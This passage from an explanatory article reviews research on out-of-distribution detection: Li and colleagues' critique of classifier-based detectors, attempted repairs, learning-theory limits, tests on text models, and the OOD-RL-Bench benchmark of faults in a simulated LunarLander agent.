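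A developer can't fix this in advance because the useful features depend on the outliers. With one ViT, using the 32 feature directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist plants considerably worse.

The oracle only estimates the unavoidable error. It draws a flat boundary through the feature space, and a curved one might separate images that it can't. On the other hand, it trains on the same outlier dataset it is tested on, so it may rely on features of that dataset that are unrelated to new classes.

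### Five attempted repairs

Li and colleagues then tested several popular fixes. One of these, outlier exposure, improved detection on most of their CIFAR-10 tests but lowered the classifier's accuracy on images with a changed appearance by more than ten percentage points.

Adding an extra class for everything unknown worked only when the training and test outliers were alike. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

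Bayesian methods and ensembles measure uncertainty about a network's weights, for instance by comparing several networks. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, because fewer settings of the weights remain plausible. But training a classifier on more pictures of cats and dogs doesn't make it any less likely to encounter an aeroplane. In an experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training data grew.

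Generative models estimate how probable an image is under the distribution of normal data, which seems closer to the goal. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example that a better estimate can still give worse detection. Normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal data ranks points as more anomalous the further they are from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more anomalous and gets 92%. It does better because the outliers' curve is shifted to the right, which nobody could learn from the normal data.

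Li and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining on more data helps. But with ImageNet as the known data and ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, the oracle's error was still over 5% for the largest DINOv2 network, and the best existing score performed well below the oracle.

### How much of the argument stands

The three-class network is an extreme case, since its training did very little to make it learn what dogs look like. Fort and colleagues' results show that a network with broad pretraining can separate very similar classes. DINOv2's remaining 5% error is a real limit, but a detector that came close to it would outperform most of those in use.

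The second premise also matters less when the aim is to catch the classifier's mistakes, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend. Uncertainty about the label is then sensible to measure, because the classifier may well mislabel a picture of two objects. Li and colleagues' objection applies mainly to detectors meant to find new classes.

An imperfect detector can also be useful. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are outliers, and a detector catches 40% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of normal images. It catches 40 outliers and raises 495 false alarms. This may be worthwhile for a biologist who can check 535 photographs in an hour, but the detector would be useless in a car that brakes at every alarm.

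Learning theory supports part of the argument. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied whether a detector trained only on normal data can approach the best possible performance for every combination of normal data and outliers in a given collection. They proved that this is impossible under some broad conditions, including when the normal and outlier distributions can overlap, but possible under narrower ones.

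For example, suppose 20% of normal images fall in some region of the feature space, and half of all inputs are outliers. If all the outliers fall in that region too, a detector should reject everything there, even though this means wrongly rejecting normal images that make up 10% of all inputs. If the outliers fall where there are no normal images, it should accept everything in the region and can avoid all mistakes. The training data are the same in both cases, so no detector can learn from them which rule to use.

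This problem isn't specific to classifiers. Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. With $\pi$ as the share of outliers, that probability is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

The formula needs the distribution of outliers, $p_{\text{out}}$, which is unknown, so any method has to make some assumption about it. Their argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a detector can work for every kind of outlier, but it doesn't show that classifier-based detectors are useless where the likely outliers are easier to predict.

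### Text classifiers and a simulated lander

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020) ran similar tests on text. It compared classifiers ranging from simple word counts to the pretrained network RoBERTa on how well their softmax scores detected outliers. Fort and colleagues cite it as evidence that pretraining also improves detection in text.

Li and colleagues found that out-of-distribution detectors failed severely with BART, a pretrained language model they used to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96% of the time on familiar data, but detectors set to accept 95% of familiar examples also accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI and 92% from QNLI. SNLI uses the same three labels, so under OpenOOD's definition a detector should accept it. QNLI has a different task, which pairs questions with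 passages that may answer them, so it is the better example of failure.

A model that writes free text has no fixed list of labels, so a benchmark needs another way to define outliers. *OODBench* uses images in which familiar categories look unusual. According to Luo and colleagues, it has about 40,000 pairs of objects and categories, and vision-language models must say whether an object is present, count objects, and answer questions that require logic. This tests whether the models can handle unusual images, not whether a detector flags them.

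Detection is difficult for agents because their actions affect what they observe next. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards. The paper demonstrates it on one agent that lands a simulated spacecraft in the game LunarLander. It fits eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then runs 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through the flight.

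The best detector on average, with an AUROC of 87.4%, learns how the craft normally moves. From the current state and action, several networks each draw predictions of the next state. The score is the squared distance from the actual next state $s_{t+1}$ to the closest prediction:

$$S_t = \min_{m,k} \lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \rVert^2$$

Here $m$ indexes the networks and $k$ indexes their predictions. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 64.9%. The table shows the best detector for each fault, chosen after the test, so a user who had to choose one beforehand would do somewhat worse.

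| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sensor readings | Statistics of recent readings | 99.9 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Statistics of recent readings | 99.8 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Statistics of recent readings | 99.9 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density estimate | 99.7 |
| Readings that arrive late | Motion model | 69.7 |
| Engine control that sticks | Density estimate | 91.9 |
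| Every movement exaggerated | Motion model | 92.7 |
| Exaggeration that grows slowly | Motion model | 86.9 |
| Exaggeration only when the main engine fires | Motion model | 63.6 |

Mittag and colleagues compare each faulty flight with normal flights at the same points in the flight, because some detectors' scores change during a flight even when nothing goes wrong. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flight paths diverge, had seemed good only because its scores differed between the early and late parts of normal flights. In the matched comparison, it fell to 53.9%.

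Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. The low score for the main-engine fault may partly come from the labels. The benchmark marks every step after the fault begins as anomalous, including those when the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the engine fires on 30% of the steps after the fault begins, a detector that flagged exactly those steps would have an AUROC of only 65%.

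Mittag and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of their software, and results from one agent in one simple game can't show which detector would suit a robot. Earlier benchmarks for such agents changed the physics of simulated worlds or corrupted what the agent observes. Their software combines both kinds of fault, and other researchers can add their own detectors and faults.
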